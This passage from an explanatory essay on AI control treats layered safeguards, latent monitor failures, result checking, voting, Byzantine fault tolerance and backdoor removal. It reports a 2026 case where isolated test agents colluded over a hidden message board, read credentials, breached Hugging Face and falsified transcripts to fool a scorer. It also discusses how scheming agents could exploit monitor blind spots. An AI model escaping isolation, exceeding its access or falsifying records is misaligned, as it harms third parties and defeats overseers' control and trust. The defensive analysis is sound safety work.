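A control evaluation measures the safeguards as they are on the day of the test. Any of them could stop working the next day, and the company might not find out, because the others are meant to prevent the harm that would reveal the failure.

### How a broken monitor goes unnoticed

Suppose the coding company's agent attempts 20 harmful actions a year, mostly by mistake. The three checks each miss 10% of them and fail independently, so the company can expect an accident about once in 50 years. Then an engineer changes the format of the agent's logs. The monitor can't read the new format and approves everything it receives. The reviewer and the access restrictions together still stop 99% of harmful actions, so the company can now expect an accident about once in five years. The risk has risen tenfold, but no customer has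 noticed any change. The only sign is that the reviewer sends back more of the agent's work, and nobody tracks how often that happens.

This is a latent failure, a defect that goes unnoticed because other layers still work. It also makes the next failure more dangerous. If a busy team later starts approving changes without reading them, only the access restrictions are left, and the company can expect two accidents a year, even though it may have had none before.

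A clean record is weak evidence that all three checks work. The company has a 98% chance of getting through a year without an accident if the monitor works, and an 82% chance if it is broken. If the managers started the year thinking the monitor was equally likely to be working or broken, a clean year should raise their confidence in it only from 50% to about 54%.

A company with no other safeguard would notice the broken monitor much sooner, probably within a month or two, because its accidents would go from about one every six months to about one every two and a half weeks. That company is far less safe, but the extra layers that protect the first company also prevent most of the accidents from which it could have learned that the monitor was broken.

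### What investigators found after real disasters

Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, examined features shared by several disasters, including the chemical leak at Bhopal, the explosion of the space shuttle *Challenger*, the Chernobyl reactor accident and the sinking of a ferry at Zeebrugge. Most of the systems involved had elaborate safety devices. Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, considered it an enormous engineering achievement that many dangerous technologies could now survive any single failure. But he argued that defence in depth has a drawback: it "renders the system opaque to those who control it". Automatic defences handle much of the work, and operators spend most of their time checking that the system stays within limits.

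Reason uses "opaque" in a slightly different sense from the one applied to neural networks. Engineers may understand every valve and switch in a power station and still not know which ones are working today. The coding company has both problems, because it can't explain how its monitor works and may not know whether the monitor is doing anything.

He separates active failures, which are mistakes with an immediate effect, from latent ones, which may do no damage until something else goes wrong. Operators, pilots and drivers usually commit the active failures. The latent ones tend to come from designers, managers and maintenance staff, who work far from the accident and often long before it.

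Reason's figures come from an analysis of 180 reports of significant events at nuclear power plants in 1983 and 1984. The analysts identified 387 root causes, or about two per event. People were responsible for at least 92% of these causes, but operators initiated only about 8%. Two other studies Reason cites, one of them by the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen, found that maintenance errors played a major part. The most common error was leaving out a necessary step. Such an omission is easy to miss in a backup, since a backup that doesn't work looks the same as one that nobody has needed yet. Rasmussen later made this point about redundant defences in general, noting that breaching one of them has no immediate visible effect.

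The nuclear figures support the claim that accidents have several causes, most of them away from the control room. They don't measure how long each defect had existed or whether extra defences had hidden it. Reason compares latent failures to germs that live in the body until stress or injury lets them cause disease. He says this comparison is still too vague to be a workable theory, and that it would be of little use if people could identify latent failures only after an accident. A complex system probably contains more latent failures, but a simple one has fewer defences, so it takes fewer failures to cause an accident. He therefore doesn't conclude that simple systems are always safer.

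Managers may be slow to look for these failures because they get much better information about production than about safety. A company can see at once how much software its agent wrote this week, but a week without accidents could be due to good safety or luck. Reason adds that managers who receive bad news sometimes blame careless operators and point to the safety devices already in place. Managers can then treat a long list of safeguards as grounds for not investigating.

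People also switch defences off, often for reasons that seem sensible at the time. The test plan at Chernobyl required operators to disable the emergency cooling system, and they later disabled the reactor's remaining defences as they struggled to keep it running. OpenAI also switched safeguards off for a test in 2026.

### Three ways in which a backup can backfire

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that more guards could make the sites less secure. He gave three reasons, which Ghaffarzadegan later tested in a computer simulation in *How a System Backfires* (2008).

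First, each extra part can add a new way for everything to fail at once. Sagan's example, as Ghaffarzadegan retells it, is an aircraft with extra engines. A second engine helps if the first stops, but a fire in either could bring down the plane. Suppose each engine has a 1% chance of stopping during a flight and a 0.01% chance of a fire that destroys the aircraft. (Real engines are far more reliable.) If the plane can fly on one engine, the chance of a crash is about 1% with one engine and 0.03% with two. A third engine makes almost no difference, and a fourth raises the chance to 0.04%. In the earlier examples, common-cause failure limited how much extra layers could help, but here an extra layer increases the risk.

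A guard who works for the attackers is a guard force's equivalent of the engine fire. Bunn and Sagan's *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* describes how two Sikh bodyguards killed the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi in 1984. Her Sikh bodyguards had kept their posts after she ordered a violent crackdown on Sikh separatists earlier that year. A second AI monitor could likewise be an insider if it shares a scheming agent's aims. Even an honest monitor needs access to logs and its own passwords, which somebody might steal. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents read 956 of the company's stored secrets in July, including credentials from one of its security monitoring tools.

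Sagan's second reason is shirking, where people put in less effort because they expect someone else to do the job. In *With safety and security, more can be less*, the design researcher Norman (2004) gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed on its return to Earth, apparently because somebody had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft. Norman suspects that they missed the mistake partly because there were so many of them, though nobody knows what a smaller group would have found.

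Reviewers have to shirk quite badly before adding more of them does harm. If one attentive reviewer misses 10% of harmful actions, three reviewers who miss them independently will still miss fewer as long as each misses less than 46%. If each misses 50%, together they miss 12.5%, which is worse than the one attentive reviewer. The coding company's reviewer might also relax because the monitor has already approved a change, which would weaken the human check without any visible sign of trouble.

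The third reason is overcompensation, in which people take more risks because they feel safer. Norman says that drivers with seat belts go faster, and that operators of a machine with a second limit detector are willing to run past the first. If the coding company adds a check that cuts accidents tenfold and then gives the agent ten times as much work, it will have as many accidents as before. That may be reasonable, because the company also gets ten times as much work done. It is less reasonable if the new check doesn't work as well as the managers think, or if they respond to it by removing another.

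A fourth problem, Norman adds, is that dedicated workers will get around a safeguard that stops them from doing their jobs. They prop open locked doors and write down long passwords. More training won't necessarily help, he says, because the best and most motivated people do this too.

In Ghaffarzadegan's simulation, adding guards eventually reduced security because it let in more infiltrators, and shirking worsened the decline. Overcompensation didn't cause a decline by itself, but it left the force more vulnerable to infiltrators. The simulation can help check whether Sagan's reasoning is consistent, but it isn't evidence about real guards. It assumes that the force's capacity to supervise its members stays constant as the force grows, and this assumption produces much of the decline.

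### Bunn's reply about the extra guards

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepts that guards affect one another and suggests more ways extra guards could do harm. A site that recruits in a hurry may check backgrounds less carefully, or exhaust its existing guards with longer hours. Interviews with guards suggested that both were happening at some American nuclear plants after 2001. But Bunn argues that this shows only that managers need to think carefully about the size of a guard force, not that extra guards fail to help. Sagan never recommended against hiring them.

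Adding guards can also improve security. Guards who think they would be hopelessly outnumbered may run away, as some at American plants said they would, while a larger force might stay and fight. A larger force can also require two people to be present wherever one traitor could cause a catastrophe. A single traitor is a serious problem when five guards face three attackers, but probably not when 20 do.

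Bunn then shows how much the result depends on how strongly guards are assumed to shirk. In Sagan's version, a lone guard is 75% effective, and each new guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn instead tries multiplying everyone's effectiveness by 0.85 or 0.95 for each new guard. In another version, a lone guard at a large site is 10% effective, and each additional guard makes the others 1.2 times as effective until the force reaches ten. The table gives the chance that at least one guard succeeds, calculated from these assumptions.

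| Guards | Each loses 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 | Guards help one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% | 10% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% | 37% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99.5% | 82% |
| 9 | 0% | 87% | 99.8% | 99% |

Six guards are useless under one assumption and almost perfect under another. Bunn says nobody had published data on which assumption was closer to the truth, though he finds it implausible that security would fail completely with six guards, because many sites around the world employ large forces. He recommends collecting the data from mock attacks, which American nuclear sites already held with equipment similar to laser tag. Guards know when a mock attack is happening, so the exercises are a poor test of shirking, but they had still exposed weaknesses that the sites then fixed.

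Bunn's reply is convincing but limited. Sagan's three mechanisms are possibilities, and a developer can't tell from the theory whether a second monitor would help or do harm, so the developer can't assume it helps. A control evaluation can measure the second monitor's effect by running the same attacks with and without it, although the evaluation would have to continue for months to discover whether the reviewer gradually became less careful.

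### The warnings before the Hugging Face attack

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI relied mainly on isolating each agent in its own closed environment, without access to the open internet or the other agents. This safeguard had already failed at least once, in May.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company had switched off the filters that block dangerous hacking to measure what the models could do without them. The agents also lacked two safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products: instructions to stay within bounds, and a second model that reviews risky actions. OpenAI did monitor the written reasoning of some models, but mainly that of its internal coding agents, so finding no problems there was no evidence about how agents behaved in research tests.

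General security monitoring covered the research network, and both it and OpenAI's staff noticed problems well before the break-in, which began on July 11.

| Date | Who or what noticed | What happened next | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and agents reaching the internet | The leaders responsible for incidents still didn't know of the board in early July | 46 days before |
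| June 27 | A security monitoring tool | Staff on call traced the activity to a test and let it continue | 14 days before |
| July 5 | A monitoring alert, after agents had overloaded a shared service | Staff took the service offline and repaired it, and tests resumed on July 7 | 6 days before |
| July 19 | A security monitoring tool | Staff stopped the tests and found the link to Hugging Face the next day | 8 days after |

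OpenAI later searched its records and found that the first unexpected use of the shared service was on April 20, which was 82 days before the break-in began. Agents were on the internet again by July 8, the day after the tests resumed.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents had joined the attack. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models. The three researchers didn't assess how OpenAI had investigated the incident or what it planned to change, so the account of who noticed each warning comes mostly from OpenAI.

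Only part of this was a latent failure hidden by other layers. The isolation had failed by late May, but the agents hadn't yet caused any damage that forced the company to act. The monitoring then worked several times, but the information either didn't reach the right people or didn't persuade them. Reason had written that feedback can't improve safety unless people act on it promptly and effectively. He borrowed a distinction from the sociologist Ron Westrum between repair, where an organisation fixes the particular fault, and reform, where it treats the fault as a sign of a wider problem. On July 5, OpenAI's staff repaired the service by blocking the weaknesses they had found, but the company restarted the tests before its incident leaders understood that the agents had been cooperating.

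Isolation may also have encouraged overcompensation. A company would be unlikely to run its most capable hacking models without their usual filters unless it trusted the environment around them. OpenAI had a good reason to remove the filters, since a test with them on would have measured the filters as well as the model. But removing them made OpenAI rely much more heavily on isolation, the safeguard that the warnings in May and June were about.

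OpenAI says that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI also says that, in preliminary experiments, the reviewing model from its products would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. Both claims are plausible, but OpenAI made them after it knew what to look for. The monitor's alert would have been the fourth warning before the break-in, so the new rules for responding may matter more than the new monitor. OpenAI now expects the teams on call to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

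Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face caught and contained the attack, then disclosed it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 events from its records, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe.

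The two companies linked the break-in to OpenAI's agents on July 20 by comparing what they had found. OpenAI's staff had discovered Hugging Face passwords in files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. Each company's records were hard to interpret without the other's. OpenAI learned that its agents might be responsible nine days after the break-in began, and it might have taken much longer if Hugging Face had kept quiet.

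Anthropic and Meta also said in the following weeks that their models had hacked real systems during tests, according to Axios. Anadolu Agency (July 2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that the breaches by Anthropic's models dated back to April and happened in misconfigured evaluations. Anthropic was relying on the test environment to keep its models away from real targets, but the misconfiguration left that safeguard incomplete. The earliest breach happened three to four months before the public disclosure at the end of July. Anthropic may have known for part of that time, so this is an upper limit on how long the breaches went unnoticed.

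These cases show that a developer can go weeks or months without recognising that its isolation measures have failed. They can't be used to estimate how often layers hide failures, because failures that are still hidden go unreported. METR has called for independent investigations of such incidents, and The Decoder has asked which safeguards were active at the time. Without that information, an outsider can't tell whether a safeguard failed, was switched off, or worked and was ignored.

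### When one check reveals that another has failed

Extra layers can also reveal failures. When the coding company's monitor broke, the reviewer began to receive all 20 harmful actions a year instead of the two that the monitor used to miss. A reviewer who catches 90% of them would go from about two catches a year to 18. The company could expect three catches in the first two months, compared with the usual one every six or seven months. If it recorded each catch and investigated why the monitor let that action through, it would probably discover the fault that spring, whereas a company that waited for an accident would wait five years on average.

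Both companies have the same layers and the same fault, but one treats a catch by the reviewer as a failure of the monitor, while the other treats it as proof that the system works. The information helps the first company only if someone with the authority to stop the agent sees the count of these failures. OpenAI had much of the information in June but let the test continue.

Counting catches can't reveal a fault in the last layer, because nothing behind it catches what it misses. But the company can test that layer directly by attempting a harmless action it should block. Suppose each of the three layers breaks without warning once every five years on average and stays broken until the next test. The table shows how much the interval between tests matters if the layers fail independently and the company tests them at unrelated times.

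| Time between tests | Share of the time a layer is broken | Harmful actions missed by one layer | Harmful actions missed by all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 0.8% | 11% | 0.12% |
| One year | 9% | 18% | 0.63% |
| Five years | 37% | 43% | 8% |

With monthly tests, the stack performs almost as well as in the original calculation of 0.1%. With a test every five years, it is only slightly better than one working check. Since the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI has been adding automated tests of whether its security controls still work, and tripwires meant to catch an intruder. Bunn's mock attacks serve the same purpose and also test whether the guards respond.

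A record is useful only if the agent can't change it. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it saw affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders or monitors. The two findings may concern different records, and according to both reports, the agents were mainly trying to fool an automated scorer rather than people. But a company that judges its safeguards by their logs should keep those logs where the agent can't write to them.

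Even with an accurate record, a company can underestimate how many harmful actions got past every layer. Suppose the monitor flags actions without blocking them, as OpenAI's mostly does, so the reviewer sees everything too. Out of 1,000 harmful actions, each catches 900, and 883 of these are the same. The monitor has caught 98% of what the reviewer found. If the company assumes that the monitor caught the same share of all harmful actions, it can estimate the total as 900 × 900 / 883, or about 917. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. Between them, the monitor and the reviewer caught 917 different actions, so the company would conclude that they had missed almost none, when they had missed 83.

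The monitor and the reviewer have in fact both missed 83 harmful actions. This uses the earlier example, in which a tenth of harmful actions are hard to catch and each layer misses 91% of those. The two agree so closely because they both catch the easy actions, and the hard ones they both miss appear in neither record. The agreement between OpenAI's monitor and its employees' reports has the same weakness. To find out how many actions both miss, the company would have to plant hard ones itself and count how many were caught.

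## Getting reliable results from components nobody trusts

The coding company has had to learn about its monitor by counting its failures, because nobody can explain the neural network inside it. For some tasks, a user can do better by proving that a result is almost certainly right, even if nobody understands the component that produced it and, in some cases, even if that component is hostile. The user still has to understand what the proof relies on, but that can be much simpler than the component.

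### Checking the answer instead of the program

A user can check a calculator's division by multiplying, without knowing how the calculator divides. In his introduction to Coe's *Inside the Pentium FDIV Bug*, Andrew Schulman divides 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 on a cheap calculator and gets 1.3338204. To check the answer, he multiplies it by 3,145,727 and gets 4,195,834.8, which is close enough for an eight-digit calculator.

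The numbers come from a fault in Intel's Pentium processor, released in 1993. A year later, a number theorist, Professor Nicely, noticed that his Pentium sometimes divided wrongly. For Schulman's division, a faulty Pentium gave 1.3337391. Multiplying that by the divisor gives about 4,195,579, which is 256 less than the number being divided. According to *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), Intel considered the fault "an extremely minor technical problem" before public criticism made it replace the chips. In *Reflections on the Pentium division bug*, Blum and Wasserman (1996) proposed building checks into hardware and software to catch such errors as the machine runs.

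Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan (1989), in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, introduced the program checker, which tests a program's answer to one particular question. The checker accepts the answer if the program is right on every question, and it rejects a wrong answer with a probability as close to 1 as the user likes. The guarantee about wrong answers has to hold for every possible program, including one written to fool the checker. Accepting one answer doesn't guarantee that the program's other answers are right, but a program with many faults can still be useful on the questions it gets right.

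### Twenty coin-toss tests

Matrices are grids of numbers, and multiplying two of them with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns each takes a billion multiplications by the ordinary method. Rūsiņš Freivalds found a way to check the result with much less computation.

Suppose a program returns C as the product of A and B. The checker tosses a coin 1,000 times to make a list r of zeros and ones. It multiplies B by r, then multiplies A by the result, and compares the final list with C × r. Multiplying a grid by a list takes only a million multiplications, so the test takes about three million. If C is correct, the two lists always match.

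Suppose C is wrong, and let D be the difference between the true product and C. D has a nonzero entry somewhere, and the test misses the error only if D × r is all zeros. If the checker tosses the coin for that entry's column last, that toss determines whether the entry is added to the sum of those already selected from its row. At most one of the two outcomes can make the total zero, so the test misses the error at most half the time.

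For example, suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the program gives 51 instead of 50. The table shows all four possible pairs of coin tosses.

| Coin tosses (r) | A × (B × r) | C × r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Missed |
| 1, 0 | 19, 43 | 19, 43 | Missed |
| 0, 1 | 22, 50 | 22, 51 | Caught |
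| 1, 1 | 41, 93 | 41, 94 | Caught |

If the checker repeats the test 20 times with new coin tosses, its chance of missing a wrong answer is at most (1/2)²⁰, or less than one in a million. For the large grids, the 20 tests together take about 6% as many multiplications as the original calculation.

### Why multiplication works here

Multiplying the failure rates of the company's three checks gave the wrong answer because some harmful actions are hard for every check. Freivalds' test has no such cases. Whichever wrong answer x the program gives, the test's chance of missing it, θ(x) in Eckhardt and Lee's notation, is at most 1/2. The chance of missing x 20 times in a row is therefore at most (1/2)²⁰. The user doesn't need to know how θ varies or assume that the tests are independent. The checker makes them independent by tossing new coins for each test.

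The program must give its answer before the checker tosses the coins, because a hostile program that had all 20 lists in advance could always find a wrong answer that passes. Each list puts one condition on a row of D, and a row has 1,000 entries, so many rows that aren't all zeros satisfy all 20 conditions.

A check that never changes has the same weakness. Mascagni, Ji and Li (2017), in *Gaussian Variant of Freivalds' Algorithm for Efficient and Reliable Matrix Product Verification*, studied a version of the algorithm that uses random numbers from a bell curve instead of coin tosses. They point out that, unlike deterministic methods, theirs leaves no pattern of faults completely undetectable.

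Fresh random numbers take time to produce, so Wasserman and Blum, in *Software reliability via run-time result-checking*, suggested preparing them in advance and reusing them. This is reasonable for a faulty chip, which isn't trying to evade the checker. A hostile program might read the stored numbers, or learn about them from which of its answers the checker rejects.

The coding company couldn't get the same guarantee through random monitoring alone. Suppose it had 100 monitors and picked one at random after each action. If all 100 miss a certain kind of flaw, θ for that flaw is still 1, and the agent can exploit it every time. Freivalds' test works because there is a proof that every wrong answer fails at least half of the possible tests, and nobody has a similar proof for harmful actions.

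### What the user still has to trust

Freivalds' test meets Yudkowsky's demand for a short, solid story about why a system is safe. The story holds for any program that does the multiplication, as long as the checker is correct, the computer running the checker works, and the program can't interfere with the checker or predict the coin tosses.

A programmer can write Freivalds' test in a few lines, but other checkers are harder to get right. *Does Your Result Checker Really Check?* (2004) describes attempts to use formal methods to validate checkers from LEDA, a commercial library of geometric and other algorithms. It warns that building a checker for most problems is error-prone and takes ingenuity and a good knowledge of the subject, and one of its case studies found a logical error.

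The test also checks only the answer. A hostile program could return a correct matrix and also copy a password to somebody else's server, so the user has to confine the program as well as check its output. Confinement matters much more for a coding agent than for a calculator, because most of what the agent does is take actions.

The last thing to understand is the specification, the precise statement of what counts as a right answer. For a matrix product, this is a line of algebra that mathematicians agreed on long ago. *Computationally Sound Proofs* (2000) extends checking far beyond such problems. It shows that every computation has a short certificate that it was done correctly, given either an idealised source of random values or a new assumption about which problems are hard for computers.

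In principle, a company could use such a certificate to confirm that a piece of code came from a neural network with particular weights and wasn't tampered with along the way. The certificate wouldn't show that the code was harmless, because it proves only that the computer ran the network as its weights specify.

### Outvoting faulty parts

When users can't quickly check an answer, they can sometimes ask several components and take a vote. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (given as lectures in 1952, published in 1956), the mathematician John von Neumann asked how well this could work if every part of a machine sometimes failed, including the part that counts the votes.

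His basic method is to run three identical machines on the same input and take the majority answer. If each is wrong with probability η, and they fail independently, at least two are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. For machines that are wrong 10% of the time, this is 2.8%. If the vote counter itself fails with probability ε, the probability of a wrong result becomes:

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

With a vote counter that fails 0.5% of the time, the three machines together are wrong 3.3% of the time. Tripling that arrangement and adding another vote counter lowers the error rate to 0.8%, and tripling again lowers it to 0.52%. Further rounds hardly help, because the result always comes from one final vote counter that fails 0.5% of the time. If vote counters fail one time in six or more, repeated voting eventually makes the result no better than a coin toss.

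Von Neumann avoided relying on a single final vote counter by replacing each wire with a large bundle of wires. A bundle means "yes" if at least 93% of its wires carry a signal and "no" if at most 7% do, so no single part decides the result. He considered a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes that was meant to run for eight hours between errors. If each basic part failed once in 200 operations, meeting that target would require about 14,000 wires for every wire in the original design. Using a quarter more wires would make the computer 1,600 times as reliable.

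He thought this was impractical with the technology of the time, but it proves that a machine can be far more reliable than any of its parts. Gács (1986) wrote that reliable computation with unreliable components requires massive parallelism.

The proof works without anyone knowing why a part fails, as long as parts fail independently and not too often. If they fail more than about 1.07% of the time, the bundle method can't be made as reliable as the designer wants. Von Neumann assumed independence to simplify the calculation, but admitted that it would be "a good deal more realistic" to let failures depend on one another and on the state of the machine. For example, if three copies of a program have the same bug, they all give the same wrong answer, and a majority vote accepts it.

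### When a faulty part can lie

Von Neumann's parts fail at random, but a hostile component could do worse, such as sending one message to half the system and a different one to the rest. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease proved how many such components a system can tolerate. They imagined generals camped around a city who must agree whether to attack or retreat. The generals can communicate only by messenger, and some are traitors.

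Three generals can't reliably agree on a plan if one of them is a traitor. Suppose a lieutenant hears "attack" from his commander, but the other lieutenant tells him the order was "retreat". The first lieutenant can't tell whether the other is lying or the commander gave two different orders. He has to attack, because the commander may be loyal. But if the commander is the traitor, the other lieutenant was told to retreat and has to obey for the same reason, so the two loyal lieutenants do different things.

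With four generals, the three lieutenants can tell one another what they heard, and each can follow the majority of the three reports he then has. A group needs at least 3f + 1 members to cope with f traitors, so ten generals can cope with three. If the generals can sign their messages in a way that nobody can forge, the loyal ones can agree however many traitors there are.

The theorem covers any behaviour from the traitors, so it doesn't depend on what they want or how clever they are, but it does require a limit on how many there are. It guarantees agreement, but not necessarily a good decision. Lamport and colleagues want to stop a few traitors from making the loyal generals adopt a bad plan, but they don't define a bad plan because this is "hard to formalize". They say that a faulty sensor in a computer may supply meaningless data, and that their method can only ensure that every processor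 uses the same data.

### Ten copies of one model

Suppose the coding company ran ten copies of its agent and had them vote. According to the theorem, the vote could tolerate up to three traitors. But the copies all have the same weights, so probably either all ten are traitors or none are. If there is a 10% chance that the model is scheming, there is a 10% chance that the vote is worthless, which is no better than using one copy.

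Ten different models would be better than copies of one model. If each had a 10% chance of scheming, independently of the others, the chance of four or more schemers would be only 1.3%. The real chance could be much higher, because different models tend to share faults. Voting among copies of one model can still remove errors that vary from one run to the next.

Lamport and colleagues point out that majority voting works only if all the sound processors give the same output for the same input. Ten honest agents could fix a bug in ten different ways, all correct. The company could instead ask the models a yes-or-no question, such as whether a proposed change is safe, and let any one of them block the change. A single honest and competent model would then be enough to stop a harmful change, although a single faulty model could stop all the work.

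### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Voting and checking both leave the faulty component unchanged, but a user can sometimes remove a hidden fault without finding it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) showed this for backdoors, which let an attacker secretly control what a model does on certain inputs.

In their example, a tax authority buys a model to screen tax returns for fraud. The model is right 90% of the time, but the seller has built it so that a small change to any fraudulent return, such as writing the address differently, makes the model accept it. Only the seller can work out which change to make, so the seller could charge tax evaders for it. Shafi Goldwasser and other colleagues showed in 2022 that in some cases nobody can detect a backdoor like this without breaking standard encryption.

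The 2024 paper compares its solution to washing your hands. You can't see germs, but washing removes them if they are there and does no harm if they aren't.

The underlying idea dates from the 1980s. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers, keeps only the last three digits, and gets a random 15% of questions wrong. To add 7 and 5, the user picks a random number, such as 38, and asks the program for 7 + 38, which is 45, and 5 − 38, which is 967 because numbers below zero count back from 1,000. The user then asks for 45 + 967, which is 1,012, and the last three digits give the answer, 12.

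The user never asked for 7 + 5, so it doesn't matter if the program gets it wrong. All three answers are right about 61% of the time (0.85³). If the user repeats this with 101 random numbers and takes the majority answer, that answer will be wrong about 1% of the time.

The errors in this example fall at random, but an attacker would choose the most useful places for them. The methods in the paper therefore query the suspect model only on inputs that each look like an ordinary random case, whatever the user wants to know. The backdoor can't affect many ordinary cases without making the model noticeably less accurate, and the user can measure accuracy with a modest number of examples. An earlier defence, randomised smoothing, queries the model on inputs close to the real one. This doesn't stop a backdoor, because the attacker can corrupt all of those inputs too.

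The user can turn the answers to random questions into an answer to the real one only if they know what kind of pattern the true answers follow. If the true answers lie on a straight line, for example, any two of them determine the rest. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this works when the true answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or what they call a Fourier-heavy function. The last group includes short decision trees and rules that depend on only a few of the inputs.

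For a Fourier-heavy function, the method finds which simple patterns contribute to the suspect model's answers, then uses clean data to measure how much each one should contribute. An attacker can't hide an important pattern without making the model visibly inaccurate.

Where the guarantee applies, the cleaned model is "essentially the same" as one from a set of clean models that the defender chose without reference to the suspect one. The defender doesn't need to see the suspect model's weights or assume anything about the attacker's methods. The only security assumption is that the attacker doesn't control the true answers.

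That assumption is also the main restriction. Goldwasser and colleagues show that no method of this kind can work for every possible distribution of data. Their results for linear and Fourier-heavy functions also require inputs spread evenly across the whole range. In the basic linear case, the suspect model must be much more accurate than the answers the user gets back. With 100 input variables, its errors on most inputs must be no more than a two-thousandth of the error allowed in the final answer. But the method needs no correctly labelled examples, whereas training a new linear model would need more of them as the number of variables grew.

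Nobody has shown that the question of whether a program change is safe follows a pattern like these, and it seems very unlikely to be close to a straight line. The paper describes its results as preliminary evidence that similar techniques might eventually work on real models.

Even a perfectly cleaned model would still make ordinary errors. If the tax authority's clean model were also right 90% of the time, it would misjudge one return in ten. The seller would no longer have chosen those errors, but a tax evader who could submit many versions of a return might find some by searching. A scheming coding agent could search for a cleaned monitor's errors in the same way.

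### Which parts of the agent's work can be checked

The coding company can use some of these ideas today, provided it can state exactly what it wants. The table gives some examples.

| What the company wants | How it could check | What the check doesn't cover |
|---|---|---|
| The new routine sorts a list correctly | Confirm that each output is in order and has the same items as the input | Anything else the routine does while running |
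| The agent changed only the files named in the task | Compare all the files before and after | Whether the changes are good |
| The program never reads past the end of a list | Require a formal proof and check every step automatically | All other kinds of flaw |
| The program contains no hidden flaw | No complete check, because nobody can list everything that counts as a flaw | |
| The program does what customers need | Ask customers and watch how they use it | Needs that nobody mentions |

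For the first three, it doesn't matter whether the agent is honest, or whether anyone knows how it wrote the code. The third also moves most of the work to the agent. Finding a proof can be very difficult, but a fairly simple program can check each step.

Even a simple specification can be wrong. If the company checked only that the sorted list was in order, a routine that threw away every item and returned an empty list would pass. Somebody who understands sorting would probably notice the mistake, because the specification is one sentence long while the routine may have hundreds of lines. Omissions from a long specification are likely to be harder to notice, particularly if the agent wrote it.

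"Harmful" is much harder to specify than "sorted". Deleting a customer database is usually a disaster, but it may be what the company wants after moving the data to a new system. The company can forbid the agent to delete any database without a person's approval, and can check exactly whether the agent followed that rule. But the rule only approximates what the company cares about, so it will sometimes block useful work and miss other kinds of damage.

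The actions that are easiest to specify may also be the ones the company already catches. In the earlier example, three similar layers missed 7.5% of harmful actions, and nearly all of those were hard ones, such as subtle flaws in a program. Adding a perfect checker for every easy action would leave the miss rate at 7.5%. A perfect checker for half of the hard actions would lower it to about 3.8%, but an agent that knew which half was covered would choose actions from the other half and still get past the three layers 75% of the time.

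## What one well-understood layer adds

Exact checks cover only the parts of the agent's work that the company can specify. The company could aim more modestly for a single safeguard simple enough that people can establish what it will do in every case. Computer security researchers reached the same idea about fifty years ago, after a long series of failed repairs.

### Computers that patches couldn't fix

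In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share a computer. It didn't trust any operating system to keep secret files from users without clearance, so it dedicated whole machines to one level of secrecy at a time. This may have cost an extra $100 million a year. Testers known as tiger teams broke into every commercial system they tried. When manufacturers repaired the flaws, later teams got in through different ones.

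An Air Force panel studied the problem from February to September 1972. Its report, *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), set out a plan for developing secure systems around a component called a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by any program to reach any data. A reference monitor has to meet three conditions:

- Nobody can tamper with it.
- The computer invokes it for every access, with no exceptions.
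- It is small enough for people to prove that it is correct.

In *Thirty Years Later* (2002), Karger and Schell reprint their 1974 evaluation, which compared existing systems with these conditions. The designers had tried to prevent tampering and failed. Most systems also had ways around the access check so that special software could run. The systems failed the third condition because they were too large and complex for anyone to begin to prove them correct. Karger and Schell added that a tiger team can find vulnerabilities but can't prove that none remain.

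The coding company's AI monitor could meet the first two conditions if the agent can't alter it and every action goes through it. It fails the third because it is a neural network. A restriction on which files the agent can open might meet all three.

### What testers found in Multics

Air Force officers Paul Karger and Roger Schell evaluated Multics, a shared computer system whose designers had made security a main goal from the start. They considered it more secure than other systems of the time, but they found serious flaws in its hardware, software and procedures, even though the project had less than half of one person's working time.

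To test the hardware, Karger and Schell wrote a program that tried to break a security rule about once a minute. Over a year it made roughly 69,000 attempts and detected no failure of a security component. But while experimenting with the program, they noticed that one rare sequence of instructions made the computer skip its access check. Honeywell, the manufacturer, indicated that engineers had introduced the error when modifying the machine at MIT, then made the same change at every other site. Karger and Schell found nothing wrong with the Multics design, which required a check on every access, but the modified hardware did not always perform that check.

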